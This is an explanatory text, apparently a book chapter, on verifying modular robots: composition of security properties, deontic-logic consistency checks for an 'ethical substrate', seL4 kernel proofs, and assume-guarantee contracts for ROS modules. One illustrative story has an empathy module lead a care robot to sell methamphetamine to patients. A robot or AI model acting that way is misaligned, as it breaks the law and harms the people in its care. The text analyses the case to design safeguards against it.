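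Stricter forms of secrecy can survive feedback. McCullough (1990) proposed one called restrictiveness in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. A combined system has this property whenever all its parts have it. McLean (1994) compared several others in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*. The table gives the results for connecting two systems with the same property.

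| Property | In words | Survives in a chain | Survives with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible sequence of public events can occur with any possible sequence of secret ones | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret events from a possible run leaves a possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninference | For every run, another has the same public events and no secret inputs | Yes | Depends on the systems |
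| Generalized noninterference | Any possible sequence of public events can occur with any secret inputs | Yes | Depends on the systems |

Separability excludes some harmless robots. Suppose a robot keeps a confidential log of everyone who passes it in the corridor. Visitors learn nothing secret from this, but the robot lacks separability because the log depends on public events. Zakinthinos and Lee defined a weaker property that allows public events to influence secret ones, and proved that it also survives composition.

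Feedback is hard to avoid in a robot, because its movements change what its camera sees, which affects its next movements. A property that survives only in chains is therefore of limited use. The properties in the table also concern only what is possible, not what is likely. If the medicine robot visits the sickest patient first in 99 runs out of 100 and picks a random order in the other, every order is still possible, but a visitor who guesses that the sickest patient is in the first room it visits will nearly always be right.

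### The telephone precedent

Anderson mentions *feature interactions* as a further complication. The term comes from telephone software, which had a similar problem. Telephone companies sold features such as call waiting and call forwarding separately, and a feature that worked well alone could go wrong when combined with another.

Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. If a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting should play a tone so that the subscriber can answer, but the forwarding feature should send the caller to another number. Neither feature's specification defines which should act.

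In a second classic case, which involves two subscribers, a parent blocks calls from the home phone to an expensive number. The child calls a friend, whose phone forwards all calls to that number, and the network connects them. The blocking feature still has the safety property that its engineers could have proved, since the home phone never dials the blocked number. But the parent wanted the child never to be *connected* to that number, which the blocking feature doesn't control. Treating a block on dialling as a block on connection is the same mistake as treating the arm module's limit as a limit on the hand's speed over the ground.

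A ranking can settle the conflict between call waiting and forwarding, but it does not help with the blocked number, because the two features in that case are on different people's lines and act at different points in the call. The blocking feature would need information from the friend's side of the network about where the call finally goes.

Robots are probably a harder case than telephone networks, whose features interact mostly through calls and signals that the network's designers defined. Robot modules also interact through the objects and people around them, such as crates, doors and patients.

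### Why checking pairs is not enough

An engineer might try to find such problems by testing every pair of modules. But three modules can conflict even though every pair of them is compatible. In logic, the smallest example is these three statements:

1. p
2. p implies q
3. not q

Suppose a delivery module contains "the robot works at night", a noise module contains "if the robot works at night, its warning beeper is off", and a safety module contains "the warning beeper is on". Any two of these modules are compatible, but no robot can satisfy all three. A robot that works at night satisfies the delivery and noise modules if its beeper is off, and the delivery and safety modules if its beeper is on. A robot that works only by day with its beeper on satisfies the noise and safety modules.

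The same thing can happen with speeds. Suppose the base can add at most 0.3 metres per second to the hand's speed, the arm 0.2, and a turning waist 0.2. Any two together add at most 0.5, so every pair stays within the hospital's limit of 0.6, but all three together can reach 0.7.

Testing every combination of modules soon becomes impractical, because each added module doubles the number of combinations. A robot with 20 modules has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. Each module can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty one. At one minute per test, the pairs would take about three hours and the subsets about two years.

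For logical consistency, a single check of the full set of modules is enough. A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true in the same situation. If all the statements of 20 modules are true in some situation, so are the statements of any 7 of those modules. Removing a module therefore cannot create a contradiction, as long as the remaining modules' statements stay the same.

Safe behaviour, by contrast, can be lost when a module is removed. Suppose the hospital keeps the original arm and base modules and adds a speed governor, which slows the base to 0.35 metres per second whenever the arm moves. The hand now stays within 0.6 metres per second, and the full set of modules is safe. If someone removes the governor, the hand can reach 0.75 again. The safety of the full set followed from the statements about all three modules, and it may no longer follow when one of those statements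 is removed.

Consistency is also a much weaker requirement than safety. Statements are consistent if they can all be true in at least one situation, but the robot is safe only if nothing it can do breaks the limit. Without the governor, the statements "the arm adds at most 0.25", "the base adds at most 0.5" and "the hand never exceeds 0.6" are consistent, because all three are true whenever the robot moves slowly. A consistency check when the hospital installed the arm module would therefore have found nothing wrong.

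A module can stop running without being uninstalled. On a robot that runs ROS, each node is a separate process, so the governor could crash while the arm and base keep moving. For a robot with 20 modules, engineers could allow for this by checking the full set and every set with one module missing, a total of 21 checks. Allowing for up to two missing modules would raise the total to 211, but a fault in a shared computer could still stop three at once.

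## Checking a new module against the whole robot

A robot with 20 modules needs only one consistency check of everything installed, but the check must be repeated whenever a module is added or changed. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, a chapter in a Springer volume on building ethical robots, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) propose that the robot's base software do this.

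### The care robot and its empathy module

In 2084, the company Illium Health uses humanoid robots to look after dying patients. An internal study finds that the robots' lack of empathy shortens patients' lives, which hurts profits, so Illium buys an empathy module called COLT from a start-up. Illium's chief robotics officer decides that COLT poses no ethical or physical risk and approves it.

One of the robots with COLT is caring for a historian who has leukaemia and at most three months to live. When he dies, his six-year-old daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets. Among his things, the robot finds a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that making and selling the drug is right in this case too, and instructs the robot to do it. The customers would be recovering addicts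 in Illium's care.

The start-up knows about emotions, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that such a firm has neither the expertise nor a business reason to build general ethical judgement into its product. They don't oppose empathy in robots, and they consider its absence from their own logic a deficiency. But if COLT's makers won't build in ethical judgement, another part of the robot has to provide it.

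The chapter compares two futures. In Future 1, the base software has only shallow rules, such as one against firing a loaded gun at a person, and none covers selling a drug. Any better ethical controls run above the operating system, where someone can remove them. In Future 2, the base software contains an ethical substrate that must approve every action the robot plans, including those a new module would lead to.

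The *Ethical Substrate Requirement* demands Future 2. Every robot operating system must have an ethical substrate between the sensors and motors on one side and all higher-level reasoning on the other, even if that reasoning has its own ethical safeguards. Ideally, the substrate would also certify that installing, updating or removing a module meets a minimal set of ethical conditions.

The substrate's position is meant to stop people from removing it. In a second story, terrorists steal a NATO robot and discard the excellent ethical controls that run above its operating system. The chapter compares such controls to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can disable by following instructions from the internet, leaving the car to drive as well as ever. It claims that nobody could easily re-engineer the robot this way in Future 2. That seems too optimistic, because thieves have the hardware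 and could install a different operating system. The substrate would probably protect better against a hospital technician who finds it a nuisance and wants to remove it.

### Two searches for a contradiction

To explain the check, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use *standard deontic logic*, which adds one operator to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Ob(φ) means that φ is obligatory. The other two operators are abbreviations:

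- Im(φ), "φ is forbidden", stands for Ob(¬φ).
- Op(φ), "φ is optional", stands for ¬Ob(φ) ∧ ¬Im(φ).

Every module *M* comes with a description in four parts:

⟨M_OB, M_OP, M_IM, KB_M⟩

The module's description lists what the module declares obligatory, optional and forbidden, and includes its knowledge base. The developer may write this description, or a program may generate it. As in the model of Robert, the module itself can work in any way, even "by throwing darts at a wall". Everything that follows assumes that the description is true, which is hard to establish for a module whose inner workings are hidden.

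The *local check* combines one module's description with the robot's knowledge of the world and searches for a contradiction, written ⊥:

KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ ⊥

If a prover can derive ⊥, the module fails. The *global check* adds the robot's own norms (R_OB, R_OP and R_IM) and the descriptions of all the other modules *N* and so on:

KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ (KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM) ∪ (KB_N ∪ N_OB ∪ N_OP ∪ N_IM) ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

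The chapter associates the local check with Future 1 and calls it naive. It also says that the 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues took this approach, so Bringsjord, one of the chapter's two authors, is criticising his own earlier work.

### The drug example

The chapter illustrates the difference with a simplified version of the story. Besides COLT, the robot has a module called GEN, which gathers information about the world. These are the statements as printed:

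| Stored in | Statement |
|---|---|
| Robot's knowledge | take-care-of-needs |
| Robot's knowledge | (take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money) ⇒ give-money |
| Robot's knowledge | give-money ⇒ have-money |
| Robot's knowledge | have-money ⇒ (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) |
| Robot's knowledge | sell-drug ⇒ illegal-act |
| Robot's prohibitions | illegal-act |
| GEN's knowledge | needs-money |
| GEN's knowledge | ¬other-legal-activity |
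| COLT's obligations | Ob(take-care-of-needs) |

The robot takes care of the patient's needs, and the patient needs money, so the robot gives him money, which it must first have. It can get money by selling drugs or by some legal activity, but GEN has recorded that no legal activity is available. The robot therefore sells drugs, which is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. According to the chapter, both modules pass the local check, but the theorem prover SNARK finds the contradiction in the global check.

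However, this derivation never uses COLT's obligation. The first line of the table already states, as part of the robot's own knowledge, that the robot takes care of the patient's needs, so the robot still sells drugs if we uninstall COLT.

GEN passes the local check only because that check leaves out the robot's prohibitions. If the check included the ban on illegal acts, GEN would fail even without other modules installed, although it only records that a patient is poor and that the robot has no legal way to earn money. The printed example therefore shows why a module should be checked against the robot's own norms, but not why it should be checked against other modules.

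The obvious correction is to delete the first line, so that only COLT supplies the duty to take care of the patient. But then standard deontic logic finds no contradiction at all. It passes an obligation from one act to another only under this rule:

if ⊢ p ⇒ q, then ⊢ Ob(p) ⇒ Ob(q)

The condition is that p ⇒ q must be provable from logic alone. Logic alone doesn't prove that caring for this patient leads to selling drugs, because that depends on his being poor. In this logic, "obligatory" means "true in every ideal situation", and in an ideal situation the patient may have plenty of money, so the robot can care for him and obey the law. Requiring GEN's facts to be true in every ideal situation as well would make it obligatory for the patient to need money.

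In the logic, a robot can also do what is forbidden. "The robot commits an illegal act" and "illegal acts are forbidden" can both be true, because otherwise the logic could not describe a crime. So even the printed statements do not strictly contradict each other.

For the check to work, it has to treat every duty as fulfilled. It must add each obligatory act to the premises as performed and each forbidden act as not performed. The chapter seems to assume this without stating it. It first describes the local check as a search for an obligatory act *s* and a forbidden act *p* such that *s* implies Ob(p), and then calls this equivalent to a search for a contradiction. The two are equivalent only if the robot actually does *s*. (The logic used for Robert partly builds this assumption in.)

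The following repair is a reconstruction, not taken from the chapter. It deletes "take-care-of-needs" from the robot's knowledge and assumes that COLT's duty is performed and the robot's ban is obeyed. The assumption about the ban adds ¬illegal-act. This leaves eight statements. The local checks also include the ban, to make the test harder.

| Installed on the robot | A situation in which every statement is true | Result |
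|---|---|---|
| GEN only | The robot does nothing about the patient's needs | Passes |
| COLT only | The patient does not need money | Passes |
| GEN and COLT | None | Fails |

Now the contradiction arises only when the two modules are combined. COLT's makers could not have found it, because it depends on what GEN has learned about one patient, and neither could GEN's makers, because GEN has no duties.

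A global check on the day someone installs GEN would find no problem, because GEN learns about patients by observing them and its knowledge base contains nothing yet about the historian. The contradiction appears weeks later, when GEN records that he is poor, and the robot will detect it only if it repeats the check as its knowledge changes. This is a good reason for the substrate to examine planned actions as well as installations.

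### After the alarm

If the contradiction appears during an installation, the substrate can reject the new module. The order of installation may then determine which module the robot ends up with. The substrate rejects COLT if GEN already has its facts about the historian, but it rejects GEN if COLT came first and someone installs a copy of GEN that already contains those facts. If the contradiction appears weeks later, there is no new module to reject.

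Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest repairing the modules. The substrate would look for the fewest changes that make the combined statements consistent, a method database researchers use on inconsistent records.

In the reconstruction, deleting any one of the eight statements is enough for a repair. The substrate could delete COLT's duty to take care of the patient, the fact that the patient is poor, the rule that selling drugs is illegal, or the ban on illegal acts. Each deletion counts as one change, so the smallest repair may leave the robot with no objection to breaking the law.

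Someone therefore has to rank the statements. If the substrate may never change the robot's prohibitions or its knowledge of the world, COLT's duty is the only statement it can remove, and removing it leaves the robot with no duty to look after its patient. Narrowing the duty to needs that the robot can meet legally would be better, but that is also a single change, so counting changes doesn't favour it over removing the duty.

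A person would probably first question the claim that the only ways to get money are selling drugs and some "other legal activity" that GEN has ruled out. Most hospitals have a social worker who might know of another way. If the claim is wrong, the fault lies in the robot's knowledge of the world, which the ranking protects.

After the repair, the substrate has to transfer the changes to the modules themselves, which the chapter describes as the inverse of generating descriptions from modules. An engineer could write a program to do this for a hand-written module that stores its duties as rules. But if COLT is a neural network, there may be no place in it where the duty is stored. The substrate can delete "take-care-of-needs" from COLT's description, but the network's parameters stay the same and COLT keeps instructing the robot to sell drugs.

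That would be worse than no repair, because the alarm would stop while the behaviour continued. The makers could retrain COLT, but the substrate would then have to check it as a new module. For a black-box module, the realistic options are to refuse it or to block its commands one at a time.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A set of modules can pass the global check and still be dangerous, because consistency does not guarantee safety. Suppose GEN has not ruled out legal work. The remaining statements are consistent, because the robot could earn the money legally, but they don't require COLT to do so.

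A footnote in the chapter mentions that COLT could also get around the law by inventing an equally addictive drug that no statute covers yet. If the robot's knowledge included this as a third source of money, the contradiction would disappear and the robot could sell the new drug. The contradiction would also disappear if the third source were the hospital's social worker. The result of the check depends on whether somebody has listed every way of getting money, and an incomplete list can make the check too strict or too lenient.

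The check can also raise an alarm when no module is at fault. Standard deontic logic has the theorem

Ob(p) ⇒ ¬Ob(¬p)

which the chapter explains as "if something is obligatory, its negation is optional". By the chapter's own definitions, the negation is forbidden. What the theorem rules out is a conflict of duties, in which an act and its omission are both obligatory.

But such conflicts happen in hospitals. Suppose a robot has promised to stay with a dying man and hears someone fall in the next room. Its companionship module contains the duty to stay, and its emergency module contains the duty to go. The combined statements contradict each other, yet both duties seem real, and uninstalling either module would make the robot worse. The 2006 method made some allowance for such conflicts. Bringsjord and colleagues required robots to perform their obligations "subject to ties and conflicts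 among available actions", and they provided software that let people settle questions the robot's logic could not. An ethical substrate could similarly call a nurse when duties conflict.

Other alarms would come from how developers write the lists. An entertainment module might list loud music as optional while a night-care module forbids it. Since "optional" implies "not forbidden", the two descriptions contradict each other, although the robot could obey both modules by leaving the music off. The entertainment module's developers presumably meant only that their own module has no rule about loud music. This logic also cannot refer to times, so a duty to be on the ward at noon clashes with a duty to be at the charger at midnight unless the developers write the hours into the names of the acts. With 20 modules, such alarms could be so common that staff start ignoring them.

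When the search finds nothing, that result can be conclusive for the reconstruction, which contains only seven basic statements, such as "needs-money", each of which is true or false. A program can try all 2⁷ = 128 combinations. But the chapter treats this logic as a first approximation and recommends the much more expressive logic used for Robert, or an extension of it that can represent counterfactuals such as "if Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived".

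The search for a contradiction may never end in those logics, as with the tests for akrasia. If a hospital stops the prover after an hour, it can't tell whether the modules are consistent or contain a contradiction that takes two hours to find.

Engineers can prove that a set of statements is consistent by finding a situation in which all of them are true. Programs called model finders search for such situations, but they mostly try finite ones, which is not always enough. Suppose the robot's knowledge includes the ordinary claims that every moment has a later one, that no moment is later than itself, and that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. These claims are consistent, but they can all be true only if there are infinitely many moments, so a finite search will fail.

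The 2006 method is safer than the global check when the prover runs out of time. It requires a proof that each action is permissible, so without a proof the robot does nothing. With the global check, running out of time makes the module look fine. The 2006 method still needs a consistency check, because contradictory premises would let the robot prove that every action is permissible. It seems best to check consistency first and then require a proof for each action, though a robot that waits for proofs may often stand still.

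### The kernel that inspired the substrate

The Ethical Substrate Requirement was partly inspired by seL4, the first operating-system kernel with a formal proof that its code is correct. A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions (Heiser, 2026). The central proof, which seL4's developers finished in 2009, shows that the C code does what its specification describes. Other proofs show that the kernel can stop programs from changing or learning data without permission.

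A kernel like this could do part of the substrate's job. On seL4, a program can use a resource only if it has a *capability*, a permission that the kernel enforces. If only the ethical substrate had the capability for the motors, COLT could not move the robot's hand without the substrate's approval. This would meet the requirement that the substrate be between the modules and the motors.

The kernel would not improve the judgment behind the approvals. Heiser stresses that correct code does not guarantee a good specification, since people's expectations are informal and nobody can prove that a specification meets all of them. The seL4 team narrowed this gap by proving that the specification protects secrets and data, both of which they could define precisely. "Acts ethically" would be much harder to define for a care robot, and if the definition allowed the new drug, even a perfectly verified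 substrate would approve the sale.

The proofs also rest on assumptions, which seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. They include:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel
- hardware that works correctly and that nobody has tampered with
- devices that do not misuse direct access to memory, for example by overwriting the kernel

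Camera hardware often writes images directly into memory, so a robot's builders would have to address the last assumption. The thieves in the NATO story might resort to tampering.

In July 2026 one of the assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug that let a program crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. The bug was in the cache handling, which the proof assumes is correct. Systems built with the two standard toolkits, Microkit and CAmkES, were safe because they do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it. But a component that controls free memory could have triggered it, and an installer that starts new modules on a running robot would probably need that control.

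According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the proof that the seL4 kernel protects secrets now also covers 64-bit Arm processors. A correctness proof for RISC-V, another processor design, covers the kernel version that can guarantee urgent tasks their share of processor time. A robot that has to keep its balance while COLT is computing would need such guarantees. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit that included code outside the proofs, and the AI company Anthropic reported several of the problems. As of March 2026, the proofs applied only when the kernel ran on a single processor core, according to Heiser.

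The effort required is a serious obstacle to verifying an ethical substrate in the same way. The first correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C code. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a substrate with a specification three times as long would take about 99 person-years to verify. The 2015 chapter acknowledges that few people have the training for such work, and suggests that a US military research programme that turned parts of verification into games for non-experts might help.

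AI may now be a better hope. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 writes that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt. His company sells an operating system based on seL4, so he has a stake in the claim, but it is plausible.

Even if proofs took less work, engineers would still have to check that the modules work correctly together. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the seL4 kernel, warns that proving single components correct is not enough, because the configuration and the connections must be correct too. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 at the group's university, deals with this by having engineers fix all modules and their permitted connections when they configure the system. Engineers cannot do this for a robot whose owner will later download new skills.

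### What anyone has built

When they wrote the chapter, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. Their group instead connected a set of ethical reasoning programs to DIARC, an existing robot control system. A fast, shallow program examines each situation first. If it classifies the situation as ethically serious, a second program looks for a similar past decision. If that program cannot produce an answer with enough confidence, the two more powerful logics take over.

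The chapter concedes that this design doesn't meet the Ethical Substrate Requirement, which covers all plans and all module changes. If the shallow program classified the drug sale as an ordinary errand, none of the slower programs would examine it.

Nobody appears to have published a working ethical substrate by 2026. The lab's 2019 lecture slides reuse the earlier design, and the 2021 proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues for AI that locks guns is supported by two simulations. *Machine Ethics*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject, reports only five known experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. The only one from the lab is the robot from the akrasia story.

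*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes instead that ethics modules work like device drivers. A robot that carries a gun, gives tax advice and drives on roads would need valid modules for gun law, tax law and traffic rules, and it would lose the use of its gun if the gun-law module were missing. This should discourage people from removing ethics modules, because the robot would lose the matching ability as well. But the modules could contradict each other, so the robot would still need a global check.

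The closest engineering work is on isolating modules from each other. The seL4 Foundation reports that a project called ARSENAL is putting ROS 2 on top of seL4 for military ground vehicles. Kry10's safety manual shows developers how to protect a function such as "stop the machine if a person is too near" from faults in the rest of the software. Such isolation could stop COLT from corrupting another module's memory, but not from using a permitted channel to send an instruction to sell drugs.

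## Contracts between modules

To check COLT against the whole robot, someone had to describe all the module's knowledge, requirements and prohibitions. A *contract* is a much shorter description. It pairs an assumption A about the module's surroundings, including the other modules, with a guarantee G that holds as long as A does. For the hospital robot's arm module, A could be "the load never exceeds 2 kilograms" and G could be "the hand never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second relative to the base".

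A module *satisfies* its contract if the guarantee G holds in every run in which the assumption A holds. A 6-kilogram crate violates the arm's assumption, so an arm module that drops the crate can still satisfy its contract.

### Replacing and combining modules

When the arm's manufacturer releases a new version, the hospital can install it without rechecking the other contracts if the new contract *refines* the old one. This means that the new version assumes no more and guarantees no less. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, treat assumptions and guarantees as sets of possible runs and define refinement as

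(A′, G′) ≼ (A, G) if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

A larger set A′ means a weaker assumption, and a smaller set G′ means a stricter guarantee. (Before comparing contracts, they add to each guarantee all the runs that break its assumption, because the module owes nothing in those runs.)

An arm that carries 3 kilograms and keeps the hand below 0.2 metres per second refines the old contract. An arm that carries only 1 kilogram and keeps the hand below 0.1 metres per second does not, even though its lower speed makes it look safer, because the hospital's other modules may already load it with 2 kilograms.

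Two modules are *compatible* if, in some surroundings, both modules' assumptions hold while both keep their guarantees. If a fetching module guarantees to start every shift by lifting a 6-kilogram crate with the arm, it is incompatible with the arm module wherever the robot works.

When one module's output is the next one's input, Cardoso and colleagues derive a guarantee for the pair:

- A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁
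- A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂
- G₁ ⇒ A₂
- Therefore A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂

The symbol ◇ means "eventually". The third line covers the connection between modules, where each module's guarantee must imply the next module's assumption. A chain of five modules needs four such implications, which the engineers can check without inspecting the inside of any module.

The rule doesn't cover modules whose assumptions depend on each other in a circle. It also gives no deadlines, so engineers need other tools for those. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes work by Dust and colleagues, who used a model checker to find how long ROS 2 nodes take to respond to messages and whether their buffers overflow. Their method can examine one node in isolation or a whole chain.

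### Different evidence for different modules

Cardoso and colleagues applied the rule to their inspection rover, which has three components:

- *Detection* guarantees that it reports an obstacle wherever there is one.
- *Planner* assumes that the reported obstacles are real, and guarantees plans that avoid obstacles and move only between adjacent squares.
- *Agent* assumes that the plans avoid obstacles, and guarantees that it selects the shortest.

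Applying the rule twice gives the rover's guarantee about the shortest path, but the first implication doesn't hold in these English versions. "Every real obstacle is reported" does not imply "every reported obstacle is real", and the planner needs both, because a missed obstacle could cause a collision and a falsely reported one could block the only route. Detection should therefore guarantee that it reports an obstacle wherever there is one and nowhere else.

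The contracts are written in first-order logic, but each component's engineers can use whatever checking method suits it. Cardoso and colleagues use a table of ticks for testing, simulation and formal methods to show how much confidence to place in each result. The planner and the agent get all three ticks. Detection gets one, for testing, although elsewhere in the paper they recommend simulating it too.

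The table has no rule for combining the ticks into a verdict on the whole rover. The derived guarantee needs all three contracts to hold, so Detection's single tick limits confidence in it, however good the proofs about the planner are. Confidence also falls as the number of contracts grows. If engineers are 99% sure of each of 20 contracts and the possible errors are independent, they should be only about 82% sure that all 20 hold.

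Most of the same researchers extended the method in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022), adding a rule for merging connections and a language for attaching contracts to ROS nodes. They tried the method on a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store.

| Node | Assumes | Guarantees | How they checked it |
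|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Nothing | One estimated position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | One estimated position | Reports arrival exactly when the estimate matches the destination | 47 simulated journeys |
| Radiation sensor | A reading of at least 0 | Green below 120, orange from 120, red from 250 | Proof by hand |
| Agent | A status of green, orange or red | Inspects each waypoint, then moves on or leaves | Model checking |

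They derived from these contracts that the agent's guarantee eventually holds if the position and the radiation reading are valid. The derivation uses the merging rule because the agent receives data from both navigation and the sensor. The rule assumes that an output stays true once a node has produced it. This assumption is reasonable for "waypoint 3 has been inspected" but not for "nobody is in the corridor".

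The contracts only guided the checks, since most had no formal link to the evidence, and this allowed several gaps. In the 47 journeys, the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its destination on average. Luckcuck and colleagues concluded that navigation met its contract because this was within the 25-centimetre tolerance they had set. But the worst journey ended 43 centimetres away, and the contract itself contains no tolerance. They also give a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which is impossible because a single result of 43 centimetres among the 47 would raise it to at least 3 centimetres.

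The agent's contract has a more serious error. As printed, one guarantee requires that, for every natural number *i*, the agent send the rover to the exit if the radiation is orange or red or if there is no waypoint *i* + 1. The formula omits the condition that the rover is at waypoint *i*. There is no waypoint 13, so the case *i* = 12 requires the agent to send the rover to the exit at all times. Another guarantee requires the agent to inspect any uninspected waypoint the rover has reached. The agent issues one command at a time, so no agent can satisfy both guarantees.

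The model checker could not find the error because the properties that Luckcuck and colleagues gave it express the intended rule correctly. An error like this could be dangerous in a chain of modules, because a contradictory guarantee implies every assumption and so would pass the check against the next module. No module can satisfy such a contract, but this protects the chain only if engineers check the module against the contract as written.

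A third gap is between the contracts and what the rover's owners want. The rover is required to inspect every waypoint unless the radiation is red, but the contract also sends it to the exit when the radiation is orange. An orange reading at waypoint 3 would leave nine waypoints uninspected, even if none of them is red.

Luckcuck and colleagues also replaced the agent with a version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to show that one implementation can replace another. The new agent sensibly issues no commands when the wheels are not ready, but the old contract has no such exception. By the definition of refinement, the replacement therefore assumes more than the original. Either the other contracts need to be checked again, or some module must guarantee that the wheels are ready.

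Combining separate contracts also doesn't always produce the guarantee that engineers need. For an earlier rover, the method showed that the rover recharges fully when required, but the engineers wanted to know that it never runs out of battery. They had already proved this with a different tool, after stating it as a requirement for the whole rover. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 56 published verification efforts and judged that their method would suit 20. Most of the unsuitable ones concerned swarms with an unspecified number of similar robots.

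### Bugs in ROS robots

These examples don't show how often contracts would catch real mistakes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, tested this on bugs that other developers had reported. Besides data formats, their contracts cover a module's behaviour, the hardware it needs, its permissions, how it recovers from failure, and its version. They finalised the checking program, then reconstructed the contracts from the modules' published interfaces.

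| | ROS 1 bugs | ROS 2 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs scored | 32 | 16 |
| Predicted by contracts | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted by the best existing check | 2 | 3 |

The ROS 1 bugs came from a collection of 221, most of which did not involve combining modules. Five of the ten successful ROS 2 predictions concerned changed interfaces, such as a renamed setting that another module still referred to by its old name. Three concerned message-delivery settings, which ROS 2 already checks, and two concerned modules competing for the same hardware.

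The researchers reproduced one hardware conflict in simulation. With one module sending velocity commands, a wheeled robot moved forward between 0.37 and 0.77 metres in four seconds. When a second module also sent commands to the same topic, the robot moved at most 0.08 metres and turned unexpectedly. In a separate test, a module that did not correct for the difference between the camera's and the base's coordinates would have missed its target by 1.3 metres.

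The checker raised no false alarms on 16 combinations from which the researchers had removed the fault, but it wrongly rejected one of six that the original developers had repaired. This makes it a useful filter, but it missed 22 of the ROS 1 bugs and 6 of the ROS 2 bugs. It also depends on developers describing their modules truthfully. Neither set contained a bug caused by conflicting permissions, so the results provide little evidence of how the checker would handle modules that conflict over whether the robot may touch people.

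### Computing what a new module must guarantee

Damera and colleagues start from the opposite end. If engineers have a contract for the whole robot and contracts for all modules but one, they can calculate the contract for the missing module. The result is called the *quotient*. With C₁ for the robot and C₂ for the existing modules, it is

C₁/C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

For the hospital robot, C₁ requires the hand to stay below 0.6 metres per second relative to the ground. C₂ is the arm's contract, which assumes a load of at most 2 kilograms. The missing module drives the base and chooses what to fetch. It may assume that A₁ holds and that the arm keeps its guarantee (A₁ ∩ G₂). It must both keep the hand below 0.6 metres per second relative to the ground (G₁) and never load the arm with more than 2 kilograms (A₂). Limiting the base to 0.35 metres per second meets the speed requirement.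 The part of the formula after ∪ only lifts these requirements when the module's own assumption fails.

A developer given only the speed requirement would have no reason to think about the crate. Damera and colleagues give a similar example from a simulated ROS 2 warehouse robot, which has to stay 0.4 metres away from a worker crossing its path. Its perception module locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A steering module could meet a distance requirement and still turn the robot so fast that the perception module reports the worker in the wrong place.

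Ordinary unit tests are unlikely to reveal that one module breaks another's assumptions, because they usually replace the neighbouring modules with ideal stand-ins. For example, a stand-in that always reports the worker's true position doesn't rely on any assumption that the steering module could break. The problem may become more common as language models write more of the modules, because a model works from the task description it receives, which may omit assumptions that engineers learn about in design reviews.

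### A self-defence contract

The following worked example applies the method but does not come from these papers. It uses the improved version of Robert's self-defence module, which strikes only when a push is hard enough to topple Robert. Robert now detains people as well as sparkbots.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| selfd | No detained person is within reach | Robert never strikes anyone who is not attacking |
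| deta | None | After an order to detain someone, Robert holds that person against its chest until a handler takes over |
| Whole robot | Handlers may order a detention at any time | Robert never strikes anyone who is not attacking |

Before the handlers install deta, Robert has no module that takes hold of people, and the handlers keep detainees away from Robert. Selfd's assumption is therefore met, and the robot's guarantee follows from selfd's.

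When someone proposes installing deta, the check takes three steps. Robert's contract allows a handler to order a detention. Deta guarantees that a detained person is then within reach. Selfd assumes that this never happens. So before Robert moves, the installer can refuse deta and report which assumption failed.

A check for compatibility alone would have missed this, because both modules satisfy their contracts as long as nobody orders a detention. The installer would have accepted deta on the condition that nobody used it. The engineers must also check that the combined contract refines the contract for the whole robot, which allows orders at any time.

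One repair is to make selfd ignore pressure from anyone Robert is holding. Selfd then needs a signal that Robert is holding someone, which deta must send before the arms close. Selfd's new assumption is "whenever a detained person is within reach, the signal is on". This is weaker than the old one, since it also holds if no detained person is ever within reach. The guarantee stays the same, so the new contract refines the old one. Owners of robots without deta can therefore install the new version too.

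Deta's new contract adds the signal to its guarantee, so it refines deta's old contract. The guarantee now implies selfd's assumption, and the combination passes. However, Robert no longer defends itself against the person it is holding. If selfd also guaranteed to stop every attack, its makers would have to weaken that guarantee and check every module that relied on it.

Some contract checkers would miss the original conflict. Qin and colleagues' installation check covers software versions, hardware, permissions and modules that claim exclusive use of the same part. It might reject deta because deta and selfd both claim the arms, but it doesn't compare their assumptions about people. The separate check for combinations compares these assumptions, but it is designed for modules that run in sequence, and selfd doesn't wait for deta's output.

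### The assumption nobody wrote down

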